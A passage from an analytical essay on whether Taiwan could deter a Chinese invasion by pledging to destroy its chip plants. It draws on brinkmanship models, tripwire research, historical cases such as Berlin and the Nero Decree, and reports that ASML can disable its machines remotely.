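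Schelling pointed out that a risk like this can deter even if nobody has deliberately threatened it. Taiwan has this deterrent whether it wants it or not, but it can't strengthen it just by talking. It would have to raise the risk itself, for example by keeping smaller stocks of fuel and chemicals. That would go against its ordinary interests, because customers want plants that are hard to stop. In July 2026 the economics ministry defended the resilience of the chip supply chain and rejected a warning by Pat Gelsinger, the former head of the American chipmaker Intel, that a disruption to Taiwan's energy supply could devastate the world economy, according to Focus Taiwan's *MOEA says Taiwan supply chain resilient amid Gelsinger warning* (2026). Backup power and larger stocks would help Taiwan survive a blockade, but they would also give Beijing less reason to fear that the plants would fail.

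### What a pledge adds

Let b be the chance that a war ruins the plants for good without any order, and let q be the chance that Taiwan carries out a pledge to destroy them if they survive the fighting. The two combine in the same way as the chances of a supplier ban and of demolition did earlier, so the total chance of losing the plants is

b + (1 − b)q.

Suppose again that China stays out once this total reaches 0.5. If the war could not harm the plants, q would have to be at least 0.5. If b is 0.3, q has to be only about 0.29, because 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.29 is just over 0.5. Taiwan could then deter an invasion even if Beijing thought Taiwan would probably break its promise. If b is 0.5, the risk of war damage is enough to deter China without the pledge.

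This makes the pledge easier to defend against the objection that nobody would believe it. Critics who accept that war would endanger the plants have to argue that Beijing would put the chance of deliberate destruction below 29%, which is harder than arguing that Taiwan would probably hesitate.

The formula can mislead because q may depend on the kind of attack. The plants are most likely to survive a short, well-planned attack, which would also leave Taiwan the least time to act. Beijing might put q at 0.4 for a long war but at 0.2 for a quick one. With b at 0.3, the total would fall from 0.58 to 0.44, and the threat would no longer deter Beijing.

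### Risk that builds up in a blockade

In a blockade, the danger would build up gradually. If the plants had a 2% chance of suffering a lasting loss each day, the chance of losing them would be about 45% over 30 days (1 − 0.98³⁰) and would pass 50% on the 35th day. Even at 1% a week, the rate Schelling used as an illustration, the chance would reach about 41% over a year.

Small daily risks solve part of the credibility problem. Taipei would find it very hard to order the destruction of its largest company, but it could credibly refuse Beijing's demands for one more day at a 2% risk of that destruction. The daily risk would probably rise over time, because stocks run down and tired crews make mistakes. This resembles Schelling's description of Western forces in Europe as a series of tripwires, each attached to a chance mechanism, with the daily probability of disaster increasing as the enemy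 moves from one to the next.

Accumulated risk is most useful as a deterrent before the blockade begins. A Chinese government that expected Taiwan to give in after 30 days would have to accept a 45% chance of losing the plants. If 20 days passed without a disaster, the risk over the remaining ten would be about 18%. A government willing to start the blockade would therefore be even more willing to continue it, unless the daily risk had risen or it now expected Taiwan to hold out longer.

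Twenty safe days would not show that Beijing had overestimated the danger, either. Schelling compared that mistaken inference to surviving a round of Russian roulette and deciding that the game is safe.

### Who gives way first

Taiwan would run the same risk as China during a blockade, and it has more to lose if the plants go. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, gives a way to work out which side would hold on longer. He defines a state's resolve as the largest risk of disaster it would run if it could be sure of prevailing otherwise. Let w be what the state gains if the other side gives way, s what it loses by giving way itself, and d what it loses in the disaster. Running a risk r is worth w(1 − r) − dr on average, and giving way is worth −s. The two are equal when

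r = (w + s) / (w + d).

Suppose China blockades Taiwan to extract a political concession. For Taiwan, w is 20, s is 40 and d is 100, so its resolve is 60/120, or 0.5. For China, w and s are each 10 and d is 40, so its resolve is 20/50, or 0.4. China would give way first. If both governments knew these numbers, China would never start the blockade, because it would run a risk and gain nothing.

If China asks for less, so that Taiwan would lose only 10 by giving in and China would gain only 5 by winning, Taiwan's resolve falls to 0.25 and China's to 0.33. Taiwan would then give in at once because its plants are too valuable to risk over a small demand, and China could later make another.

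If China demands the whole island, s may be far larger than d for Taiwan. The formula then gives a result above 1, so no level of risk to the plants would make Taiwan surrender. China may also refuse to back down at any level of risk, if its leaders think retreat would be worse than losing the chips. Powell says that brinkmanship, the competition in running shared risks, can explain a dispute only if both sides regard the disaster as worse than giving way. Nuclear war easily meets that condition, but the loss of a chip industry may not, which is another form of David Sacks's objection. A shared risk to the plants is therefore better suited to disputes over limited demands than to a war over Taiwan's independence.

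In Powell's model, crises happen only when it is unclear which side is more resolute. Each side holds on, hoping the other will quit, and both run the risk until one does. He compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but every bidder pays the second-highest bid. Since even the loser pays, a state bids much less than its maximum. In one of his examples, a state that would accept a 10% risk in return for certain victory runs a risk of about 1.5%. If Beijing and Taipei behaved like this, one would usually back down long before the risk reached the most it would tolerate.

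Making the crisis more dangerous would not necessarily help Taiwan. According to Powell, *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (Nalebuff, 1986) showed that when risk rises faster, both sides quit sooner, and the total risk they run stays the same. More fragile plants would therefore shorten the contest without changing who won it. For example, a government prepared to run a total risk of about 18% would hold out for ten days if the risk were 2% a day, but only five if it were 4%.

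Dixit and his colleagues model the missile crisis as a contest of this type in thirteen daily steps. Neither side knows how much the other fears a war. The side that fears it more concedes early, so each day without a concession suggests a tougher opponent, and two governments that have both held out for weeks may be the least likely to stop. They guess that the daily risk of catastrophe started at 1% and rose sharply towards the end, reaching certainty on the last day if neither side conceded, because the American invasion plans would then have gone into effect. In the model, the chance of a concession falls steeply in the last two days, when the danger is growing fastest, and the total risk of disaster over the crisis is nearly 60%. They stress that the inputs are informed guesses, so the pattern is more useful than the figure.

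They also point out that a threat must come with an assurance that backing down will end the danger. Ending a blockade might not end the danger to chip plants. Engineers who had left might stay abroad, and customers might have moved their orders. The more of the industry Beijing expected to lose anyway, the less it would gain by backing down.

### How an attacker could lower the risk

China has some control over b. It could keep its fire away from the plants, spare the power stations that supply them and promise the staff good treatment. The Beijing account Hupan Kanju recommended assurances meant to satisfy professionals who want room to advance and families who want stability. The plants could stop if these people left. If such measures cut b from 0.3 to 0.1, Taiwan's pledge would need a q of 0.44 instead of 0.29.

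*Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a state can coerce a nuclear-armed rival more effectively if it has a limited conventional option, one that can succeed without escalating beyond the level it wants to avoid. Seizing a small outlying island might be such an option for China, since it would pressure Taipei with little risk to the chip plants. *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power* (Powell 2015) starts from a similar trade-off between power and risk. In its model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolute side.

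An attacker might instead use more force to end the war quickly. In Schram's *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (2025), the chance of an accidental nuclear exchange depends on how long the fighting lasts, so states have a reason to make wars short and one-sided. Schram suggests that this may help explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian revolution of 1956 so decisively. Suppose a war would last 30 days on average, with a 2% risk each day that the plants are destroyed. In a model like Schram's, the chance of losing them is 0.02 / (0.02 + 1/30), or about 38%. If the war would last only five days on average, the chance falls to 9%.

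China can reduce the danger to chip plants from shortages or from nearby fighting, but reducing one tends to increase the other. Its better choice depends on which danger is greater. Shortages of power, chemicals or engineers get worse with time, so a quick assault would avoid much of that danger. Damage from nearby fighting depends more on how violent the fighting is. If a five-day assault raised the daily risk to 10%, the chance of losing the plants would be 33%, almost as high as in the longer war. A blockade would spare the plants from bombardment but give shortages time to develop.

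### Wishful thinking

Neither government could measure b or q, and an attacker that wants to invade can choose low estimates. If the true values are both 0.3, the total risk is 0.51, just enough to deter China in the example. But if Beijing estimated each at 0.2, it would calculate the total risk as 0.36 and invade.

Able people made much larger errors in 1962 when they estimated the chance of war over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Daniel Ellsberg, then a young analyst in one of the American working groups, and his immediate superiors put it at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, because they thought the Soviet Union was so outgunned that it had to back down. Kennedy put the chance at 20% on the day the blockade began, and others later attributed to him an estimate of between one in three and even. Ellsberg came to believe that the higher estimates were right, because he had not known at the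 time how far the leaders were losing control. Khrushchev may have sent the missiles because earlier encounters had persuaded him that Kennedy was weak.

Beijing could also make the opposite mistake and overestimate the danger, which would help Taiwan. But Chinese planners who wanted an invasion would have a motive to assume that their missiles were accurate, the engineers would stay and Taipei would back down. A public pledge makes the last assumption harder to hold, but it can do little about the other two.

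## What event should trigger destruction

A threat to destroy the plants must specify what would trigger their destruction, or Beijing cannot know what to avoid. McKinney and Harris named confirmation of an invasion as the trigger, but an invasion could begin in several ways, and China could put heavy pressure on Taiwan without invading.

Strategists sometimes use the word "tripwire" for an event that sets off a response. They also use it for soldiers stationed on an ally's territory so that an attacker would have to kill them and bring their country into the war. A state that stations soldiers this way tries to commit itself to fight for its ally, whereas a trigger at the plants would commit Taiwan to harm itself.

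### From a blockade to troops at the gates

Taiwan may sacrifice plants it could have kept if the trigger comes too early, or let the invader capture them intact if it comes too late. With the example values used earlier, destroying the plants leaves the defender worse off by 100 − 125c, where c is the chance of defeat, so the defender gains only when c is above 0.8. The chances in this table are invented.

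| Event | Chance of defeat after it | Cost of destroying the plants then | Chance of finishing in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine or blockade | 0.2 | 75 | close to 1 |
| Seizure of an outlying island | 0.24 | 70 | close to 1 |
| Missile strikes | 0.4 | 50 | 0.9 |
| Landing | 0.6 | 25 | 0.8 |
| Troops at the plant gates | 0.96 | −20 (a gain) | 0.3 |

In a quarantine, Chinese coastguard ships would stop and inspect some of the vessels bound for Taiwan. In a blockade, the navy would close the ports. Taiwan might outlast either one or negotiate an end to it, so destroying the plants at this stage would probably be a waste and would leave Beijing with less to lose by invading. Waiting carries little risk of capture, because no Chinese troops would be near the plants, though shortages might stop production anyway. Beijing could also evade a trigger based on a quarantine or blockade by letting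 food through, pausing the operation every few days, or calling it a customs inspection or an exercise. In 2024 Chinese forces openly rehearsed an encirclement of Taiwan in what ChinaTalk called "punishment drills".

China might begin with the outlying islands. Yadav and Reason cite a 2001 analysis by Piers Wood and Charles Ferguson, who thought China could take Kinmen and its neighbours, then the Penghu Islands, before attacking Taiwan's west coast. China could gather overwhelming numbers for each step and train its forces between steps. Kinmen is only a few kilometres from the Chinese coast, and losing it would barely weaken the main island's defence, so destroying the plants over it would be premature. Ignoring the loss of Penghu, which lies in the strait, would be riskier because China could use it as a base. If the trigger were the seizure of an island, Beijing could avoid it by cutting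 the island off until its garrison surrendered.

Missile strikes would be hard to deny, but it might be unclear whether they were the start of an invasion or a punishment that would end in a ceasefire. A government that waited to find out might lose the communications and staff it needed to carry out the threat. McKinney and Harris quote a 2013 Chinese military textbook that urges commanders to surprise the enemy and "paralyze" its operational system. Beijing could do some of this damage with cyberattacks instead of missiles. ChinaTalk reports five million cyberattacks a day on Taiwan's government agencies, so a trigger that included cyberattacks would already have been met.

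A landing on the main island would show that Beijing wanted the territory, but the first day might reveal little about who would win. McKinney told ChinaTalk that China would need about half a million soldiers on the island, which would mean moving 50,000 a day across the strait under fire. Waiting for a landing might also leave little time to destroy the plants, because demolition can take much longer than planned, as it did at Balikpapan. The attack could even begin before any landing from the sea. Yadav and Reason list air assaults and infiltration by special forces among the approaches that Chinese planners have studied for seizing ports, and either might bring troops to a plant before anyone had confirmed a landing.

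Once troops were at the plants' gates, Taiwan would have little left to gain by waiting and almost no chance of acting on a false alarm. But it would also be least likely to finish destroying the plants. The attacker could evade this trigger by arriving quickly, or by surrounding a plant and offering its staff good terms.

If the trigger were a landing, Beijing might see a 40% chance that the order to destroy the plants would be given and an 80% chance that it would succeed if given, for a 32% chance of losing the plants. If the trigger were troops reaching the plants' gates, those chances might be 90% and 30%, for a 27% chance of loss. Neither would deter an attacker who would hold back only if the chance of losing the plants were at least 50%.

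Taiwan might do better with an event between the two, such as the loss of a port large enough to bring in heavy reinforcements. If Beijing saw a 75% chance that Taiwan would give the order at that point and a 70% chance that the destruction would succeed, the overall chance of destruction would be just over 52%. But the two sides might fight over a port for days, leaving it unclear whether Taiwan had lost it, and a direct raid on the plants would bypass the trigger. Troops who could hold off an attack on the plants would also help. If they raised the chance of finishing the destruction after attackers reached the gates from 30% to 60%, the overall chance with that trigger would be 54%.

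Taiwan can announce a late trigger well in advance. Yadav and Reason think the best time to make the threat is at the start of an invasion or while Beijing is openly threatening one, before it has committed many resources. A threat made after the fleet has sailed is likely to be less effective, because turning back would then publicly humiliate China's leaders.

### Small steps

Schelling used the term salami tactics for taking something in slices so thin that the other side never finds one worth fighting over. In *Arms and Influence* he compared this to a child who has been told not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in, then stands up, then wades a little. No step differs enough from the last to justify a punishment, and soon his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight.

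Suppose, as before, that Taiwan's people value remaining free at 1,000 and the plants at 100. If China took away that freedom in twenty equal steps, Taiwan would lose 50 with each step. No single step would justify destroying the plants, but the total loss would be ten times the plants' value. Taiwan's government could argue that it was defending the whole 1,000 each time, but destroying the plants would not reverse the last step or prevent the next one.

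A very large threat can deter a small step even if it is not very believable. If China would gain a concession worth 1 from a quarantine and lose 7 if the plants were destroyed, a 14% chance of destruction would be enough to deter it. But Taiwan would lose 75 by destroying the plants during a blockade, so Beijing might put the chance at 5% or less. Beijing could also start with something smaller than a quarantine, see that Taiwan left the plants intact, and lower its estimate before the next step.

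Taipei could leave the trigger vague so that Beijing would not know how far it could go. China would then find it harder to stop just short of the trigger, but the vagueness would also make it easier for Taipei to back down, as a vague pledge would.

### The cost of false alarms

Any trigger that works quickly can also go off by mistake. Suppose a pledge cuts the yearly chance of an invasion from 3% to 2%, and an invasion would do Taiwan 400 units of harm on average, including any damage to the plants. The pledge then prevents an average of 4 units of harm a year. If destroying the plants by accident would do 100 units of harm, a 4% yearly chance of such an accident would cancel that benefit. Above 4%, Taiwan would be better off without the pledge.

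At that break-even point, an accident that destroys the plants would be twice as likely as an invasion in any given year, and the chance of at least one accident over ten years would be about one in three. The limit is lower if an invasion would otherwise leave the plants intact and useful to Taiwan. Carrying out the pledge would then add as much as 100 to Taiwan's losses from an invasion, or an average of 2 a year, and the pledge would do more harm than good once the yearly chance of an accident passed 2%.

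Requiring more than one sign of an invasion would reduce accidents. Suppose there are four tense episodes a year, such as large military exercises, and a warning system has a 10% chance of mistakenly reporting an invasion during each one. Relying on one system would produce at least one false alarm in 34% of years. Requiring two independent systems to agree would cut this to 3.9%, just under the 4% limit, and requiring three would cut it to 0.4%. But if each system had a 90% chance of detecting a real invasion in time, the chance that all three would detect it in time would be only 73%.

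The systems might not be independent, either. A broken cable or a successful cyberattack could make several give false reports at once. Unlike an automatic mechanism, officials could check the reports before acting, but this would take time. China could exploit the delay by holding frequent exercises near Taiwan. If Taipei responded by demanding more proof, an attack disguised as an exercise would have a better chance of reaching the plants before Taiwan destroyed them.

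An early trigger has more chances to go off by mistake, because inspections at sea and large military exercises are much more common than soldiers at a factory gate. But not every false alarm ends in destruction. Taiwan has already had what McKinney called "a few false invasion warnings", and the plants are still running. Those warnings are a reason to doubt the pledge only if Taiwan adopts a mechanism or an order under which they would have led to the plants' destruction.

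### Destroying the plants in stages

Taiwan could make its response more proportionate by threatening to destroy only part of the industry at first. If it divided the plants into five equal parts, Taiwan would lose 20 and China 1.4 each time Taiwan destroyed one. After a Chinese step that caused Taiwan a loss of 50, destroying one part would be worthwhile if it had at least a 40% chance of making China reverse the step. Destroying all the plants would not be worthwhile even if it were certain to work.

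A threat to carry out one stage of the destruction could deter a quarantine that would win China a concession worth 1. If Beijing saw an 80% chance that Taiwan would follow through, its expected loss would be 1.12. If Taiwan instead threatened to destroy everything and Beijing saw a 5% chance that it would, the expected loss would be only 0.35.

One stage of destruction would do very little to deter an invasion. In the earlier example, China gained 2 from conquest and another 3 from intact plants, so a loss of 1.4 would not stop it. Taiwan would have to convince Beijing that the remaining stages would follow, so the threat to destroy everything would again have to be credible.

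Each stage also leaves fewer plants to threaten. After three of the five stages, only two-fifths of the plants would be left for China to capture or lose. Capturing them would be worth 1.2 and losing them would cost 2.8, so the chance of destruction needed to deter an invasion would rise from 50% to 80%. After four stages, losing the rest would cost China less than it gained from conquest, so no threat to the plants could deter it. Starting early would also give China a reason to hurry if it wanted any of them.

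Taiwan's losses might not divide so evenly, because customers could leave after the first demolition and reduce the value of the remaining plants. A government might therefore begin with a step that, unlike demolition, it could undo, such as halting shipments to Chinese customers. China would lose the shipments immediately and would get them back by ending the pressure.

### The Berlin garrison

During the Cold War, Western troops were stationed in West Berlin, which lay deep inside communist East Germany. Schelling put their number at 7,000 Americans, or 12,000 including allies, far too few to hold off the Soviet army. But he wrote that they could die in a way that "guarantees that the action cannot stop there". Their deaths would make Americans want revenge, and doing nothing would damage America's reputation. Moscow would therefore expect a wider war and leave the city alone.

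Dan Reiter and Paul Poast argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) that small forces like this do much less to deter attacks than Schelling believed. Archives that opened after he wrote show no sign that Stalin in 1948, or Khrushchev in the 1950s and early 1960s, intended to invade West Berlin. Soviet and East German officials discussed refugees, recognition of East Germany and closing access to the city, but not an invasion, even as a contingency. The garrison therefore did not stop a planned attack. The risk of war with the United States may still have been so obvious that nobody bothered to plan an attack, and the archives are less useful for ruling that out.

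West Berlin also shows how an attacker can apply pressure without setting off the tripwire. In 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals into the city despite the Western garrison there, leaving the Western powers to supply the city by air or fire the first shot.

Reiter and Poast think the main weakness of a small force is that the attacker may win before help arrives. Strategists call such a quick conquest a fait accompli. The other side must then either accept it or fight a destructive war to reverse it.

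Korea is their best case. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin asked how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin declined. By September, North Korea estimated that only 500 to 2,400 American troops remained. Kim promised a victory within days, and in April 1950 Stalin approved the attack on condition that it be quick, so that the "Southerners and Americans should not have time to come to their senses". After the invasion began in June, Stalin reacted to early American losses by telling Kim to hurry.

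The United States did intervene, so Stalin's bet failed, but the prospect of killing a few hundred Americans had not deterred him. Reiter and Poast acknowledge that the evidence does not prove the troop withdrawal was necessary or sufficient to cause the invasion. Other things had also changed, including the communist victory in China. They also argue that a large British force in Belgium could have deterred Germany in 1914, while a small one would not have. This is a judgement about a deployment that never happened, though German planners did worry about meeting the British army there.

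Some evidence supports the other side. In *Being There* (2017), Gartzke and Kagotani used data since the Second World War and found that American allies were better protected when more of America's military strength was on their territory, and worse protected when more of it was only nearby. Their measure covers large and small forces together, so their result does not show that a small garrison is enough. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 University of Chicago dissertation, does defend small forces, arguing that nationalism would compel their home state to fight.

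### Do soldiers' deaths bring their country into a war?

The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward tested part of Schelling's argument on the American public. They described an early experiment in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea are a viable tripwire?* (2018). They showed 1,200 online participants five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, and randomly varied 15 details, including the number of American troops in the attacked country.

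Support for intervention was about three percentage points higher with tens of thousands of troops there than with none, and a few thousand troops had about the same effect. An alliance treaty added about five points. Expectations about the war mattered much more. Support fell by about 15 points if the intervention would probably fail, and by about 17 if more than 10,000 American casualties were likely instead of several hundred. A war with China could easily involve casualties on that scale, which would reduce support far more than a garrison would raise it.

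This experiment varied whether troops were present, not whether the attacker killed them. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021), a working paper by Musgrave and Ward, examines attacks on troops in two further experiments. Attacks on troops overseas increased support for escalation "only modestly", and the increase seemed to reflect a desire for revenge more than concern for America's reputation. Their later article, *The tripwire effect* (2023), concludes that the effect is at best far weaker than many analysts and policymakers assume.

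Other experiments found that deaths can make it politically harder for a leader to back down. Reiter and Poast cite work by Michael Tomz in which Americans disapproved more strongly of a president who broke a promise to repel an invader if 20 Americans had already died in the fighting. People answering a survey may react less strongly than they would to news of real deaths. But real deaths do not always lead to escalation. American troops eventually left Lebanon after the losses in Beirut in 1983, and Somalia after those in Mogadishu in 1993. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, yet President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation.

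Deterrence depends on what the attacker expects. Poast and Reiter (2021), in *Death Without Deterrence, or Why Tripwire Forces Are Not Enough*, quote a Chinese admiral who said in 2018 that the United States fears casualties most. If Beijing agrees with him, it might expect American deaths to keep the United States out of a war. Japan made a similar assumption about the United States in 1941, as did Argentina about Britain in 1982, and both were wrong.

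### Foreign engineers, owners and customers

Peter Harris told ChinaTalk that the United States cannot permanently station forces on Taiwan, so Taiwan cannot have a garrison like Berlin's. Its chip plants do have foreign shareholders, customers around the world, and foreign engineers who maintain the machines. An attack on the plants would hurt all of them, which might give their governments more reason to help Taiwan.

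Foreign engineers would be a poor substitute for soldiers because they can go home. A government that wanted to stay out of the war would probably tell its citizens to leave once the danger became serious, and China could offer them safe passage. If some stayed, Taiwan's pledge to destroy its plants might put them in danger. An engineer who died while Taiwan was destroying a plant would not give anyone an obvious reason to fight China.

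Foreign deaths would also have to change many people's minds. The Asan Institute, a South Korean think tank, cites a November 2022 poll of people in six countries allied with the United States on how their governments should respond if China invaded Taiwan. In Japan, 22% supported sending troops and 37% opposed it. In Germany, 23% supported it and 56% opposed it. Both countries supply equipment or materials to the chip industry. If foreign deaths had the same three-point effect as the presence of troops in the American experiment, support in Japan would rise only to 25%.

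Shareholders and customers cannot avoid their losses by leaving, but those losses give their governments no reason to fight unless fighting could prevent them. The event that triggers destruction determines whether Taiwan's pledge strengthens or weakens this reason.

Suppose an ally values Taiwan's freedom at 50 and, separately, a full supply of Taiwanese chips at 30. Intervening would bring the ally losses of 70 and, for simplicity, would succeed. Without a pledge, the ally might expect to get two-thirds of its chips from an occupied Taiwan. Intervening would save only the remaining third, worth 10, for a total benefit of 60, so the ally would stay out. If Taiwan had credibly pledged to destroy the plants when China was about to capture them, the ally would lose all its chips by staying out. Intervening in time would then be worth 80, so the ally would intervene. But if a blockade or the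 first missile strike had already triggered the destruction, the ally would have no chips left to save. Intervening would be worth only 50, so the ally would stay out.

Yadav and Reason warn that losing the fabs would weaken America's motive for a counter-offensive, but this applies mainly after Taiwan has destroyed them. Before then, a late trigger could give Washington a reason to hurry, provided it thought its forces could arrive in time. Yadav and Reason also note that if Washington advised Taiwan to destroy the fabs, Taipei might take this as a sign that little direct help was coming.

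## Who would carry it out

A president who decided to destroy Taiwan's chip plants would need other people to do the work, and any of them might refuse, stall or take a better offer. In the earlier example, Beijing saw a 60% chance that these people would carry out an order in time. The army, the company and the plant staff would all have to do their part, and if each were 85% likely to do so, the chance that all three would is about 61%. If China won over enough of the staff to cut their likelihood to 50%, the combined chance would drop to 36%, and Beijing's estimate of the chance of losing the plants would fall from 42% to 25%.

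### From the president to the plant floor

The president could keep postponing the order without ever refusing to give it, because there would usually be a reason to wait another day, such as a ceasefire offer or a planned counterattack. Ministers who expected to live under occupation might argue for delay, and China could promise them amnesty in return.

During an invasion, generals might send the units assigned to the plants to the front if they thought they could still win, or see no point in provoking reprisals if they thought they had lost. Destroying the plants would also go against what Chiu, the former defence minister, described as the army's duty to defend the island's strategic resources.

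TSMC's directors answer to shareholders, many of them abroad, and the government owns only a small stake. The directors could ask for a written order, a promise of compensation or a court ruling, any of which would take time. Hupan Kanju recommended promising that TSMC would keep its property rights, and this promise seems aimed at the directors. Directors who trusted it would have much more to lose by helping the government.

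The government would probably also need the plant's own staff, who know the machines and control access to them. The staff would be destroying their own livelihoods and would risk reprisals if an occupier found out who had taken part. An engineer who objected could stay at home instead of openly refusing. Offering to evacuate the staff would reduce their fear of reprisals, but it would also give them a reason to leave before the work was finished.

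### Hitler's order of March 1945

On 19 March 1945 Adolf Hitler ordered the destruction of everything in Germany that the enemy could use to continue the war, including factories, transport and communications. The order, known as the Nero Decree, made the army responsible for military sites and transport, and the Nazi Party's regional leaders (Gauleiters) responsible for industry and supplies.

Albert Speer, the armaments minister, opposed the order. He had just told Hitler in a memorandum that the economy would collapse within weeks and that the government should preserve what people would need to live. By his own account, he then travelled around Germany persuading Gauleiters, generals and plant managers not to comply. On 30 March he got Hitler to sign a new instruction, which put his ministry in charge of carrying out the order and allowed it to cripple plants temporarily instead of destroying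 them. German troops blew up many bridges, but most of the factories that had survived the bombing were not destroyed.

Much of this story comes from Speer, who told it at Nuremberg while he faced a possible death sentence. The judges counted his resistance to the destruction in his favour and sentenced him to twenty years in prison. In 2003 the historian Heinrich Schwendemann drew attention to another of Speer's memoranda from March 1945, which called for drastic measures to hold the Rhine and the Oder. Speer may have wanted to save the factories, but he was apparently also willing to prolong the war. Others had their own reasons to obstruct the order. Owners hoped to resume production after the war, workers needed their jobs, and mayors and officers wanted their towns to survive. Many of them would probably have delayed carrying it out even without Speer's help. The historian Ian Kershaw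 treats the order's failure as an early sign that Hitler was losing his authority.

If Hitler could not get this order carried out, an elected president with far less power to frighten people might also fail. But Germans had little to gain from obeying. Defeat was almost certain, and wrecking a factory in the Ruhr would have left its workers with nothing and barely slowed the Allies. In the earlier formula, D was very small and v was large. Taiwanese engineers might see more point in keeping advanced chips from China. Taiwan could also prepare a few plants in advance, whereas Hitler's order covered a whole country that was already collapsing.

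### Remote disablement

ASML might be able to stop the most important machines without help from anyone in Taiwan. In May 2024, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* cited anonymous sources who said ASML and TSMC both had ways to disable them. In a fuller version in the Taipei Times, the sources said that American officials had privately raised the danger of an attack with the Dutch and Taiwanese governments, and that ASML had assured Dutch officials it could shut down its EUV machines remotely. ASML could force a shutdown as part of the regular servicing and updates the machines need. TSMC does some of the routine maintenance itself, which gives it access to the machines' systems.

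Neither company has publicly confirmed this. ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment on the report, and the White House, the Pentagon and the US Commerce Department did not respond. According to The Register's *ASML could brick Taiwan's chipmaking machines in case of uninvited guests* (2024), ASML would not discuss a "kill switch" and confirmed only that its equipment needs a lot of maintenance.

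Taiwan's government came closer to confirming it. Days after the report, the new technology minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told a lawmaker that internet-connected smart machines, including chip tools, could be shut off remotely in a conflict, according to Bloomberg's *Taiwan Minister Says Chip Machines Can Be Remotely Shut Off* (2024). He was describing what is technically possible and did not say who would give the order. McKinney later wrote that the Dutch government had "exercised" using the switch, but Bloomberg's sources had mentioned only Dutch simulations of a possible invasion.

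During a dispute in 2026, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, asked ASML whether one of its EUV machines had reached China. ASML denied it. In a document for officials in Washington, the company wrote that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across its machines, 314 of which were in use, according to Jacobs, in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. This suggests that ASML has a working connection to the machines in normal times, though it doesn't show that the company can switch them off remotely. If Taiwan's machines went offline, ASML would notice, but it might not know whether the cause was a broken cable or soldiers in the plant.

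ASML would have its own reasons to hesitate. *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, in The Economist, reports that about a third of ASML's revenue in 2025 came from selling China older lithography tools and the parts and services for them. Beijing could threaten to end that business or offer to expand it. The Dutch government might press ASML to act, but an American request would follow a bitter quarrel, in which senior American officials told reporters in 2026 that they thought ASML was not acting in good faith.

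### Shutting the machines down or destroying them

| | Remote disablement | Physical destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to Taiwan if it holds out | Lost output until the machines restart | The plants |
| Reversibility | ASML could restart the machines, and China might learn to | Very hard to reverse without new machines from ASML |
| Speed | Almost simultaneous across all the plants, in McKinney's view | Hours or days |
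| Result of an accident | An interruption | Lasting loss of the plants |
| Communications | Needs a link from abroad, unless TSMC acts on site | Needs an order to reach people on site, unless they already have one |

Taiwan could tolerate a much higher risk of accidents with a shutdown than with demolition. In the earlier example, a pledge stopped being worthwhile once the yearly chance of accidentally destroying the plants passed 4%. If an accident caused a loss of 5 instead of 100, the limit would be 80%. But if Chinese hackers gained control of a remote shutdown switch, they could stop Taiwan's plants in peacetime or on the first day of a war.

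China could try to block the shutdown by cutting Taiwan's undersea cables, as McKinney warned. He also doubted OneWeb, the Eutelsat satellite service that Taiwan was acquiring, because its satellites do not relay data to one another as Starlink's do, which makes the service easier to jam. Even so, cutting the links might only delay the loss of the EUV machines. Bloomberg's sources said that the machines quickly stop working without ASML's spare parts. If they are right, a supply ban would soon disable the machines even without a remote shutdown.

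Officials would find a shutdown easier to order than destruction because they could undo it, but China might be able to undo it too, so it would be a weaker punishment. The chance of a lasting loss is the chance that the shutdown happens multiplied by the chance that China never gets the machines running again. Suppose Beijing sees an 80% chance of a shutdown and a 25% chance that it could revive the machines. The chance of a lasting loss is then 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%, which would deter an attacker with a threshold of 50%. If Beijing instead sees a 40% chance of reviving them, the chance of a lasting loss falls to 48%, which would not deter that attacker. If it sees a more than 50% chance of reviving them, even a certain shutdown would not be enough.

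Gilli, Gilli and colleagues give some reason to think that China would have a low chance of reviving disabled machines. In *ASML's Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (2026), they argue that having a machine would help Chinese engineers understand its components and some of its design, but would not give them the experience of making thousands of processes work together, the relationships with suppliers or the ability to maintain it. However, they were writing about a single machine that China might have smuggled in. If China captured Taiwan's plants, it would have many machines, could use some for parts and might also capture people who had maintained them. China is already making some progress, and former ASML engineers reportedly helped a Chinese laboratory build a prototype in 2025. A disabled machine would therefore still be useful for China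 to study, even if it could no longer make chips.

After a conquest, China could also try to end a shutdown by bargaining. It might offer ASML access to the Chinese market, or offer chips to countries that were short of them, if someone restarted the machines. ASML and the Dutch government would have to keep refusing for years, whereas a team that wrecked the plants would have to go through with it only once.

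Taiwan could use both methods, shutting the plants down when troops landed and destroying them only when they were about to be captured. The shutdown would do little harm if the landing failed, and it would give the government time to decide whether to destroy the plants. But officials who did not want to destroy them could treat the shutdown as enough. Speer did something similar when Hitler allowed him to cripple factories instead of destroying them.

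### What American officials have said

The United States might destroy Taiwan's chip plants if Taiwan's leaders, soldiers and engineers would not. In March 2023 Robert O'Brien, the former US national security adviser, told a conference in Doha that the United States and its allies were "never going to let those factories fall into Chinese hands". When his interviewer asked whether the plants would really be gone, he answered, "I can't imagine they'd be intact." O'Brien did not explicitly say that a plan existed, although Semafor's *The U.S. would destroy Taiwan’s chip plants if China invades* (2023) made it sound as if he had.

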